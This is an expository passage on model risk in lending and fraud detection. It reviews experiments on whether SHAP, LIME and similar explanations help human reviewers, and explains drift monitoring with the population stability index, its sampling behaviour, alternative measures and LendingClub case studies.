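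An average over all cases can hide changes in the most important ones. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, trained a model on three months of synthetic card payments and then calculated each input's share of the total SHAP importance for every later month. The distance between one month's shares and the next averaged 0.012 for all payments and 0.057 for frauds, on a scale where zero means no change. Because the model stayed the same, these changes came from the payments.

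Part of that difference is probably noise, because Wu used up to 2,000 payments a month for the overall figure but had only 258 to 592 frauds. When Wu cut the overall sample from 5,000 payments to 1,000, the distance rose from 0.009 to 0.017, and a sample the size of the fraud group would probably have raised it further. But explanations for the 1% of payments with the highest scores, which analysts would review, also changed more than average, with a distance of 0.043. A bank should therefore track explanations for its alerts separately from those for all its traffic.

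*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) reports on a fraud system that was 98% accurate over a year, but by the end 23% of its decisions fell below a threshold for explanation quality. Pathak created the quality score, which depends partly on whether the explanation methods SHAP and LIME agree, so a low score may only reflect the usual disagreement between them.

### Whether lenders should use only interpretable models

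In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. The tests above support part of her argument. An explanation of a complex model can be wrong even when the model works as intended, and an underwriter who sees only the explanation can't tell. A lender can also pick whichever of several defensible explanations is hardest to contest. An additive model's contributions are exact, so a reviewer can check the arithmetic by hand.

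Defenders of complex models usually reply that these models are more accurate and so wrongly refuse fewer people. Lenders often measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. In FinRegLab's tests, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and the boosted trees 0.871. The boosted trees therefore ranked 12.9% of such pairs in the wrong order, over a quarter less than the logistic regression's 18%. Defenders can also point out that the best SHAP tools did well in the same study, and that even a scorecard's reasons depend on the choice of comparison group.

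But the logistic regression is a poor comparison, since it had only 44 of the 652 inputs. A small neural network with the same 44 inputs scored 0.802, so complexity alone did not help. The participating companies also built six models, one of which used 20 inputs and a proprietary method designed to be easier to interpret. FinRegLab doesn't reveal which score belongs to which model, but the lowest of the six was 0.844, so this one scored at least that. It was therefore at most 0.027 below the boosted trees, about half the apparent gap between the boosted trees and the logistic regression.

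The gap may be much larger for fraud. On Wu's synthetic payments, logistic regression had an average precision of 0.22 and boosted trees 0.93, where 1 means that every fraud ranks above every genuine payment. Wu included the logistic regression only as a simple benchmark, and a carefully built interpretable model might do much better. But with a gap this large, a payment firm that used the simple model would miss many frauds or block many more genuine payments.

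A ban on complex models would therefore be hard to justify, but lenders shouldn't assume they need a complex model. A lender can build the best interpretable model it can, compare it with the complex one on the same applicants, and work out the difference in wrong approvals and refusals. If the difference is as small as 0.027, the interpretable model's exact reasons may well be worth more than the complex model's extra accuracy, particularly for a lender whose underwriters review many of the refusals.

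## Whether explanations help the experts who review decisions

Even an exact explanation is useful as a control only if reviewers make better decisions after reading it. Reviewers may like explanations, or decide faster with them, without deciding better. A fraud analyst who trusts the explanation and stops reading the file will work faster, and perhaps be happier, but may miss more fraud.

An experiment to measure what an explanation adds has to compare reviewers who see the case, the model's score and the explanation with reviewers who see only the case and the score. If the comparison group doesn't see the score, any improvement might come from the score alone.

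### A test with students

The experiments on alerts and fraud all predate 2025. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested SHAP on 159 participants. One of the researchers worked at Rabobank, but the participants were mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning, and the alerts they reviewed did not concern crime. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model was right to predict that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year.

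The students saw each of ten cases twice, first with the person's details and the model's score, then with a SHAP explanation as well. Their accuracy was 59% without the explanation and 61% with it. A further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence that the explanation had little effect on accuracy than a failure to find a difference would be. The explanations made no difference to the mental effort the students reported.

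The second experiment used predictions of pupils' mathematics results and again found no gain from SHAP. It had only 57 participants, so it could have missed a large gain. For someone who is right 60% of the time without SHAP, the results are compatible with being right between 42% and 80% of the time with it.

The explanations did influence what participants thought about. In one case where SHAP gave a pupil's absences a large value, 11 of 29 participants who saw the explanation mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't. But the first experiment's model had only five inputs, so participants could easily read them all. An analyst with a hundred inputs might benefit more from knowing which ones to look at.

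### Fraud analysts and a sample that was half fraud

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. They used real payments to an online retailer, half of them fraudulent, and the model the retailer was using. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which follows a case through each decision tree and records how the prediction changes at every branch. Each explanation listed six inputs, in red if they pointed to fraud and green if they didn't.

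| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 s |

With the score, the analysts worked a quarter faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than chance. Adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. However, the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 points. The measured gain with SHAP was almost nine points, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 18.

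The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, and it was in fact the slowest of the three methods. It listed the same input in about 90% of its explanations, so the analysts can't have learned much from them about individual payments.

### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and three analysts but new transactions. The retailer's software approves payments with a score below 500 out of 1,000 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, of which about 15% are fraudulent. The new experiment kept that rate, used 500 transactions for each condition, and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

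It also added two placebo explanations. One listed random inputs, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If real explanations help because of what they contain, they should produce better decisions than the placebos.

Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the quality of decisions by "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the values they chose, partly by consulting the analysts, the measure works out as

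regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of fraudulent payments approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

The 4 is the sale itself plus future business worth three times as much. When the retailer wrongly declines a payment, the customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. An approved fraud costs three times its value because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees and may attract more fraud.

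Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. If the analyst approves eight frauds and declines ten legitimate payments, their accuracy is 82% and their regret is 9.4%. A second analyst who approves nine frauds and declines seven legitimate payments has higher accuracy (84%) but also higher regret (9.6%).

These were the results:

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
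|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

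The score cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds without a clear change in regret. The average adds 600 seconds for each escalation, and about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, with only six from quicker reviews. A bank whose senior staff resolve escalated cases in two minutes would save much less time.

None of the explanations improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14. Analysts also took six seconds longer with LIME, but that difference could be due to chance. The placebos produced about the same regret as the real explanations.

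The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with only the data and 24% with the score. Adding explanations raised that share by more than ten percentage points, and the analysts also rated the information more highly. With the placebos, their confidence fell back to about the level with the score alone, and they rated the information worse than when they had only the data, even though it still included the same data. The analysts could therefore tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but which one they received made no measurable difference to their decisions, so a bank that had only surveyed them would have wrongly concluded that the explanations worked.

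### Why the two fraud experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the more realistic design. They describe the earlier accuracy gain from explanations as statistically significant, which overstates what Jesus and colleagues found. Their criticism of accuracy as a measure is sound, though. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approves every payment is 85% accurate, which is higher than the real analysts' accuracy in any condition. In the example with equal payments, that analyst's regret would be 13.2%.

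But the new measure would not by itself have reversed the old result, in which explanations looked helpful. If the fraud rate were 15% and all payments had equal value, the 2021 error rates would give a regret of about 13.8% with the score alone and 11.5% with SHAP explanations.

The analysts' performance with the score alone changed more. They caught 25% of the fraud in the first experiment and 49% in the second, and wrongly declined fewer legitimate payments. In the second experiment, the score alone had not made their decisions worse, so explanations had no such harm to correct. Analysts used to 15% fraud may have declined too few payments when half were fraudulent, and the first experiment gave them no way to pass on a difficult case. The small sample probably contributed too. The two experiments can't separate these causes because the researchers changed several things at once.

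### What three analysts can and cannot show

The three analysts were all the staff available for this work at the retailer, so the experiment is good evidence about that retailer's tool but much weaker evidence about analysts elsewhere. If one analyst in five benefited greatly from explanations, a random group of three would include no such analyst 51% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues found the same slowdown using a statistical model that allowed for differences between the analysts, but this can't show how a fourth analyst would respond.

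The result is also uncertain because each condition had only about 75 frauds. The share of fraud caught with SHAP could plausibly be anywhere from 27 percentage points lower to five points higher than with the score alone. A large improvement is unlikely, but a small improvement or a considerable decline is possible.

Another problem is that all the analysts went through the conditions in the same order. SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the placebos came last, so SHAP may have slowed them partly because explanations were new to them. They also approved more payments with the placebos (about 86%) than with the score alone (81%), perhaps out of habit or fatigue. The order can't explain everything, since their confidence fell with the placebos instead of continuing to rise. Varying the order between analysts would have reduced the problem.

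The analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, although they rely on it at work. In interviews, they asked to see how the highlighted inputs had related to past decisions, and suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details come first. The experiment tested neither idea, so the result is mainly evidence against giving analysts only a list of six inputs.

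### Simulated user studies

Because experiments with professionals are expensive, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the analysts with programs in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They trained each program to predict fraud from the information analysts had seen in one of the conditions, then tested it on 500 transactions. Regret was 8.1% with SHAP, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation. The uncertainty was too large to distinguish between these figures, which agrees with the experiment on people.

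This makes sense because software computes an explanation from the transaction and the model, so it contains no new facts about the customer. It could still help a person notice an overlooked detail, but a program that reads every input doesn't need that help. The programs also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud model's score did. A bank could use this method to discard poor explanations cheaply before a trial, but it would still need to run the trial.

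Martin and colleagues also tried giving the programs only the score and the explanation. With TreeInterpreter, regret hardly changed (7.2%), but with LIME it rose to 15.2%. Analysts might therefore save time by reading six well-chosen inputs instead of all 112, though Martin and colleagues did not test this on people. For payments that turned out to be legitimate, the analysts considered all the inputs about equally important, so a short list might leave out something they need.

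### Loan evaluators who saw the algorithm's rationale

The evidence from lending is newer and more favourable. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than people alone or the algorithm alone, and the size of the benefit varied across the four conditions.

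In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so evaluators usually did best to follow it. Showing them its rationale did not make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and effective. Collaboration between the evaluators and the algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals.

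Suppose an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 applications and evaluators override 60 of its recommendations. If they choose the 60 at random, they correct about six mistakes and create 54 new ones. If 40 of the overrides hit real mistakes, they correct 40 and create 20, so the total number of mistakes falls from 100 to 80, even though the evaluators disagree with the algorithm just as often. The example also shows why too much disagreement is harmful, as Wang and colleagues found. Once evaluators have corrected the mistakes they can recognise, further overrides mostly replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

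In the earlier loan example, lending breaks even at a default risk of 7.9%, so an underwriter who overturns refusals needs more than 92% of those borrowers to repay. If only two in three repaid, the lender would lose heavily on those loans.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Loan officers improved on the AI only when they had both its explanations and a large amount of information. According to *Better together* (2025), an article from Lu's business school, the default rate was 10.6% for officers working alone with about 70 facts per applicant, 5.2% for the AI alone, and 3.1% for officers who had those facts and also saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. The facts included shopping habits and phone use, which officers don't normally see.

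Default rates cover only approved loans, so officers can lower them by refusing more people. If the AI approves 1,000 applicants and 52 would default, the default rate is 5.2%. Officers who refuse 100 of those applicants, including 24 who would default, lower the rate to 3.1% but also turn away 76 people who would have repaid. Lu and Zhang report that predictions also became more accurate and gender gaps smaller, so stricter lending is probably not the only reason the default rate fell. The AI had treated online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and officers who saw this tended to correct for it.

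Lu and Zhang worked on both lending papers, so neither is an independent replication of the other. Nobody appears to have repeated the fraud experiment with a larger group of professionals.

### Whether a contradictory rationale reveals a mistake

Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators notice when an algorithm's recommendation conflicts with the factors listed for it, such as a recommendation to refuse an applicant that lists a steady income, low debts and no missed payments as the main factors. In their data, such contradictions led evaluators to disagree with the algorithm and helped them do so at the right times. General differences between how people and the algorithm assessed applicants also led to disagreement, but did not improve decisions.

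The other experiments support part of this account. Some students in the test by Weerts and colleagues reported that they adjusted the model's score when its explanation seemed counterintuitive, and the fraud analysts noticed that the placebo explanations were poor. But people can notice a bad explanation without making a better decision. The students became no more accurate, and the analysts escalated fewer payments with the placebos than with real explanations.

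A contradiction helps only if the model is wrong more often when one occurs. That may have been true of the loans in *The Power of Disagreement*, but it was less likely among the retailer's payments, because analysts saw only those with middling scores. A middling score often occurs when some inputs point to fraud and others don't, so a mixture of red and green would be normal. An explanation can also look contradictory even when the model is right, for instance if the lender chose an unsuitable comparison group or if two inputs matter only in combination.

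The field experiment varied whether evaluators saw the rationale. To test the proposed mechanism more directly, a lender could take applications with the same score, some with contradictory rationales and some without, and show the rationale to a random half of the evaluators. If the mechanism is right, seeing the rationale should improve decisions mainly on the contradictory applications. The lender should also check whether the model made more mistakes on old loans when its rationale was contradictory. If it did, software could find and refer those cases automatically.

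### Who wants explanations, and who benefits

Reviewers can also undervalue explanations that help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants more often overrode its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely financial or left out demographic details. In a further experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. A bank therefore can't judge how useful an explanation is by how often staff choose to see it. Staff paid by loan performance may also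 avoid the explanations that would reveal discrimination.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tested explanations on consumers. In the online experiment for its *Credit where credit is due* (2025), participants judged whether algorithm-assisted credit decisions were mistaken. Some mistakes came from incorrect data and others from flawed decision logic. The FCA's annex describes a control group and three groups given different explanations, with every participant judging five profiles. Listing the data used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary from an Australian finance trade body. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident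 about disagreeing with the algorithm. As with the fraud analysts, their confidence did not reliably show whether the explanation had helped. Consumers know their own income, so they might judge their own applications better than invented profiles.

### Bunq's 90% and how to test it

Firms' own claims are much more favourable than the results of the fraud experiments. *Deeploy* (2023), a case study in the UK government's collection on AI assurance, describes how the Dutch online bank Bunq uses software from the start-up Deeploy. For each transaction flagged as possible money laundering, analysts see the ten inputs that contributed most to the risk, calculated with SHAP, before clearing the transaction or reporting it to the authorities. According to the case study, explanations cut the time per case by almost 90%, and more accurate models cut the time spent on false positives by about 80%.

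A saving this large is possible, because money-laundering investigations can take far longer than the retailer's one-minute reviews and an explanation may spare the analyst a search through several systems. But the case study compares before and after without a control group, and it also describes new models and a feedback system, which could also have saved time. Analysts could also be faster because they check less.

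Bunq also reports significantly fewer false negatives. Its experts look for them by reviewing a small sample of unflagged transactions, but they choose anomalous ones, so the results don't measure how much the bank misses overall.

A fair test would send each alert at random to an analyst with or without the explanation, while keeping the model, the score and the rest of the screen the same. Every analyst should work under both conditions in varying order, long enough that the explanations are no longer new. The test should measure the time to a final disposition, including time senior staff spend on escalated cases. A placebo group would show whether the content of the explanation matters.

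A 90% saving in review time would be obvious after a few dozen alerts, but showing that the decisions are still good takes much longer. The bank could mix in altered files that analysts ought to report, as it can in quality assurance. If analysts normally catch 70% of these, the bank needs about 290 altered files per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%. To show that faster analysts catch at most five percentage points less than before, it needs about 1,040 per group, and more if analysts differ widely in how they respond to explanations. It should also include ordinary files that analysts ought to close, because analysts who reported everything would catch every altered file.

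## Comparing live inputs with the development data

Input monitoring covers every case, unlike human review, and gives results long before the lender knows who defaulted. It shows whether current applicants resemble those in the development data, but not whether the model still predicts default accurately.

### The monthly routine

For a credit model, the routine usually looks like this:

1. The lender freezes the development distribution. It records what share of the development cases fell into each band of each input and of the score, and keeps those shares until it replaces the model.
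2. It fixes the bands, often ten for the score with a tenth of the cases in each. Missing values get a band of their own.
3. Each month, it sorts new applications into the same bands and measures how far the shares have moved.
4. If the movement exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.
5. An analyst looks for the cause, such as a data fault, a new marketing campaign or a real change in who applies.
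6. The lender repairs the data, or it recalibrates the model, restricts its use or rebuilds it.

SR 26-2, the US guidance on models, leaves the statistic and the threshold to the bank.

The two groups have to be comparable. If the development data contain only approved borrowers and the live data contain all applicants, the shares will already differ on the first day.

The lender should check individual inputs as well as the score. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that two inputs can move in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged. They also recommend checking the raw values. If an income band runs from £20,000 to £40,000, the average income inside it could fall from £35,000 to £25,000 without changing the share of applicants in any band.

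### The population stability index

The usual measure of movement is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of development cases in band i and aᵢ is the share of live cases. Suppose five bands held 20% each in the development data and now hold 15%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 25%:

| Band | Development share | Live share | Difference | ln(aᵢ / eᵢ) | Contribution |
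|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | −0.02 | −0.105 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0296 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no band can cancel out another. For the same reason, PSI does not show which way the applicants have shifted. If the five live shares were in the opposite order, the total would still be about 0.03, although applicants would have become safer instead of riskier.

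By custom, lenders take no action when the PSI is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model when it is higher. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis, who also named the index. Lewis gave them in an example and did not connect them to any defined size of change or to the number of cases. Practice varies. For example, the statistics software company Minitab uses 0.1 and 0.2 in its guide, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*.

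A PSI of 0.03 can still matter to the business. If the five bands run from safest to riskiest and have default rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, the change raises the expected default rate from 5.0% to about 5.5%. The model may predict the higher rate correctly, but the lender will have 9% more defaults to pay for.

The example also shows why the baseline has to stay fixed. If one percentage point of applicants moves from the safest band to the riskiest every month, a lender that compares each month with the one before will never get a PSI above 0.002, even though the PSI against the development data is 0.17 after a year.

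### How large PSI gets by chance

Even if the applicant population has not changed, two random samples will have slightly different shares in each band, so PSI will be above zero. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that lenders were using the customary cut-offs without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

When the changes are small, ln(aᵢ/eᵢ) is close to (aᵢ − eᵢ)/eᵢ, so

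PSI ≈ Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

Multiplied by the number of live cases, the right-hand side is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a standard test of whether counts fit an expected distribution. With N development cases, M live cases and B bands, PSI divided by (1/N + 1/M) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, which gives

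expected PSI = (B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M)

Chen, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems*, restate this formula from work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With ten bands and 200 cases in each sample, the expected PSI is 9 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.09. There is a 35% chance that it exceeds 0.1 and triggers a pointless investigation. The same calculation for other sample sizes, with ten bands, gives:

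| Cases in each sample | Expected PSI with no change | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

Minitab warns that PSI tends to increase with sample size, but the part of it that comes from chance does the opposite.

A PSI of 0.1 could therefore easily arise by chance with 100 cases in each sample, but with 10,000 it almost certainly reflects a real change. Potgieter and colleagues confirmed the problem with simulated data, treating the share of development cases in each band as exactly known. With ten bands and no real change, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of trials with 50 live cases and 0.9% of trials with 100. Small samples are common in corporate lending, where some portfolios have fewer than 100 borrowers.

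Potgieter and colleagues also argue that the cut-offs miss real changes in large samples. When they simulated a population with a true PSI of 0.1, samples of 500 almost never had a PSI of 0.25 or more. But under Lewis's rule, a PSI of 0.1 calls for an investigation and only a value above 0.25 suggests rebuilding the model, so the rule worked as intended. The false alarms in small samples are stronger evidence against the rule.

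A lender could replace the cut-offs with a significance test, but in large samples such a test can flag differences too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. Under a standard test, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is only 0.15%, yet the PSI is 0.0001 and no lender would rebuild a model over the change. Testing many inputs at once also produces false alarms. If 20 stable inputs are tested monthly, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the lender should expect an average of one false alarm a month.

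An alarm makes sense only when a change is too large to be chance and large enough to matter. The number of cases determines the first threshold, and the lender has to choose the second by working out how a change would affect its decisions and losses.

### Alternatives to PSI

Several other measures suit this purpose, and du Pisanie and colleagues review most of them. Applied to the five-band example, they give:

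| Measure | How it works | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | Divides each squared difference by the development share, adds up the results and multiplies by the number of live cases | 5.8 with 200 live cases and 290 with 10,000, where 9.5 is significant at the 5% level | Flags trivial changes in large samples |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions | 0.07 | Flags trivial changes in large samples and needs bands with a natural order |
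| Largest relative change | Finds the band whose share changed most in proportion to its size | 25% | Overreacts to small bands |
| Weighted effect size | Compares each band's change with its normal spread and averages the results, with more weight on larger bands | 0.07, where above 0.1 counts as meaningful | Ignores sample size |
| Overlap | Adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band | 93% | Ignores sample size |

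Overlap is the easiest of these measures to explain to a manager because it is the share of the two distributions that coincides, here 93%. A lender can use simulation to find the level that chance alone produces for any of the measures. It draws thousands of random samples from the development shares, each the same size as the current sample, calculates the measure for each and notes the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

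Potgieter and colleagues propose a test in which the lender chooses how far each band's share may move. The test then sets green, amber and red thresholds that account for sample size. Under their suggested settings, a portfolio of 50 borrowers in five bands turns amber after a shift equal to about two borrowers per band and red after about four. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, the thresholds are about 15 and 31 borrowers per band.

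But 15 borrowers out of 10,000 is only 0.15 percentage points. The suggested tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows, and the test can again flag changes too small to matter. A large lender would do better to start with a tolerance based on its losses, such as one percentage point, and use simulation to estimate how often the test gives false alarms.

### When inputs move and when the model fails

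All these measures detect input drift, a change in the distribution of the inputs. A model can also suffer from relationship drift, in which the same inputs come to mean a different risk. The difference is easiest to see in a model with a single input, card utilisation, that predicts a 2% risk of default for low utilisation and 6% for high:

| Situation | Low utilisation | High utilisation | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | PSI |
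|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 8,000 at 2% | 2,000 at 6% | 280 | 280 | – |
| More applicants have high utilisation | 6,000 at 2% | 4,000 at 6% | 360 | 360 | 0.20 |
| Every applicant's risk doubles | 8,000 at 4% | 2,000 at 12% | 280 | 560 | 0 |
| The ranking reverses | 8,000 at 3% | 2,000 at 2% | 280 | 280 | 0 |

When the mix of applicants changes, PSI rises enough to prompt an investigation, although every prediction is still right. PSI stays at zero if every risk doubles. The model still ranks applicants correctly in that case, but those with high utilisation now have a 12% risk. The lender in the earlier examples breaks even at 7.9%, so it loses an average of £31 on each loan to this group.

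When the ranking reverses, even the total number of defaults matches the prediction, so the lender would discover the fault only by comparing predicted and actual defaults within each group.

The overall default rate rises from 2.8% to 3.6% when the mix changes and to 5.6% when every risk doubles. The lender can't tell the kind of drift from the increase alone and has to compare it with what the model predicted for the new mix.

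Inputs and relationships can also change together. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing. Everybody gains an enquiry, so scores worsen although nobody has become more likely to default. PSI would detect the rise in enquiries, but it can't distinguish marketing checks from people really looking for more credit.

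During the Covid-19 pandemic, many lenders let borrowers pause their payments without recording the pauses as missed payments. Someone who had lost a job could therefore keep a clean credit file, so a clean file became weaker evidence that the borrower could afford a loan. Comparing payment histories with the development data would have shown steady or even improving inputs despite this change.

### Evidence from LendingClub loans

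Two studies from September 2026 use loan records from LendingClub, a US online lender, to test what happens to credit models over time.

Tiwari, whose model learned from loans made up to 2016, also calculated PSI for its inputs. The largest change was in card utilisation:

| | 2017 loans | 2018 loans |
|---|---|---|
| PSI of card utilisation | 0.097 | 0.331 |
| PSI of interest rate | 0.074 | 0.153 |
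| AUC | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Default rate (19.7% in the training data) | 23.1% | 15.8% |

By the customary cut-offs, none of the listed inputs required action in 2017, and utilisation was far into the alarm range in 2018. But the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks borrowers, hardly changed, so a lender that rebuilt the model because of the alarm would have been trying to fix a ranking that had not deteriorated.

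The default rate did not move with PSI. It rose by more than three percentage points in 2017, when PSI was low, and fell in 2018, when PSI was high. These changes affected decisions even though the ranking held. Tiwari classed anyone with a predicted risk of at least 23% as a likely defaulter. Of the people in that class, 35% defaulted in 2017 and 26% in 2018, so a lender with that cut-off would have refused more good borrowers for each bad one in 2018.

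*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of model trained on about 135,000 loans from 2013 and tested on about 293,000 from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models ranked the 2016 borrowers by risk slightly more accurately than they had ranked a held-out group from 2013, but their predicted risks for 2016 were much too low. Across ten groups of borrowers, predicted and actual default rates differed by an average of seven to eight percentage points.

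Raising every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale reduced this gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Shoeibi and colleagues also trained new models on 2016 loans, but this improved the AUC by less than 0.02. Most of the problem was therefore that the predictions were too low overall, and training a new model would have added little.

They also tested whether their method could detect relationship drift by changing the recorded outcomes of some 2016 loans according to a rule. The method gave a clear signal only at the strongest setting, which altered 9.2% of outcomes, and only for one of the three kinds of model. Smaller changes in the relationship could have gone unnoticed.

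Both studies include only loans with a final outcome, and borrowers who default early reach one sooner than borrowers who repay on schedule. Tiwari's data contain 169,300 loans from 2017 but only 56,311 from 2018. Some of the apparent change in default rates, and perhaps in utilisation, may therefore reflect which loans had finished by the time LendingClub published the data.

These studies show that a PSI alarm can occur when the model still ranks loans as well as before, and that predicted risks can become badly wrong without the ranking getting worse. They don't show how often alarms predict failure, because Tiwari compared only two years and Shoeibi and colleagues did not calculate PSI. A lender could check this in its own records by calculating PSI for each past quarter and comparing it with how well the model did on that quarter's loans. The lender would need a long history. If the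 model deteriorated in two of five quarters with an alarm and in three of fifteen without one, the difference could easily be chance.

### Recalibrating, restricting or rebuilding

Recalibration suits a model that still ranks applicants well but predicts the wrong level of risk. The odds of default rose by a factor of about 1.64 between Shoeibi and colleagues' two groups of loans. If the odds rose equally for everyone, an applicant with a predicted risk of 6% had an actual risk of about 9.5%. A lender that breaks even at a default risk of 7.9% would approve this applicant before recalibration and refuse them afterwards.

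Shoeibi and colleagues could work out the right adjustment because they knew how many of the 2016 borrowers had defaulted. A lender making decisions in 2016 would have had only early signs, such as the share of new borrowers who missed their first payment. The lender would have to recheck any adjustment based on these signs as more borrowers repay or default.

Restricting the model's use suits a problem that affects only some applicants. If a new broker sends the lender many applications from self-employed people and the development data contained few, the lender can refer those applications to underwriters and keep using the model for everyone else. This also prevents many doubtful automated decisions while the analyst looks for the cause.

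Rebuilding makes sense when the ranking has failed or when important inputs have changed meaning. It takes longest, because the new model needs loans made after the change whose outcomes are known. Whichever response the lender chooses, it shouldn't clear an alarm just by adopting the latest data as the new baseline, because that would stop the alarm without changing the model.

### Data that never arrive

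A simpler failure is that some of the data stop arriving. PSI is poor at detecting this because it compares the share of payments in each band, not the total number. If a faulty connection drops 5% of payments at random, the shares stay about the same and PSI stays close to zero.

Losing a particular kind of payment may not trigger an alarm either. Suppose five bands hold 20% of payments each, and a fault removes a quarter of the payments in one band, or 5% of the total. The affected band now holds 15.8% of the payments that arrive and the others hold 21.1% each, so PSI is only 0.012.

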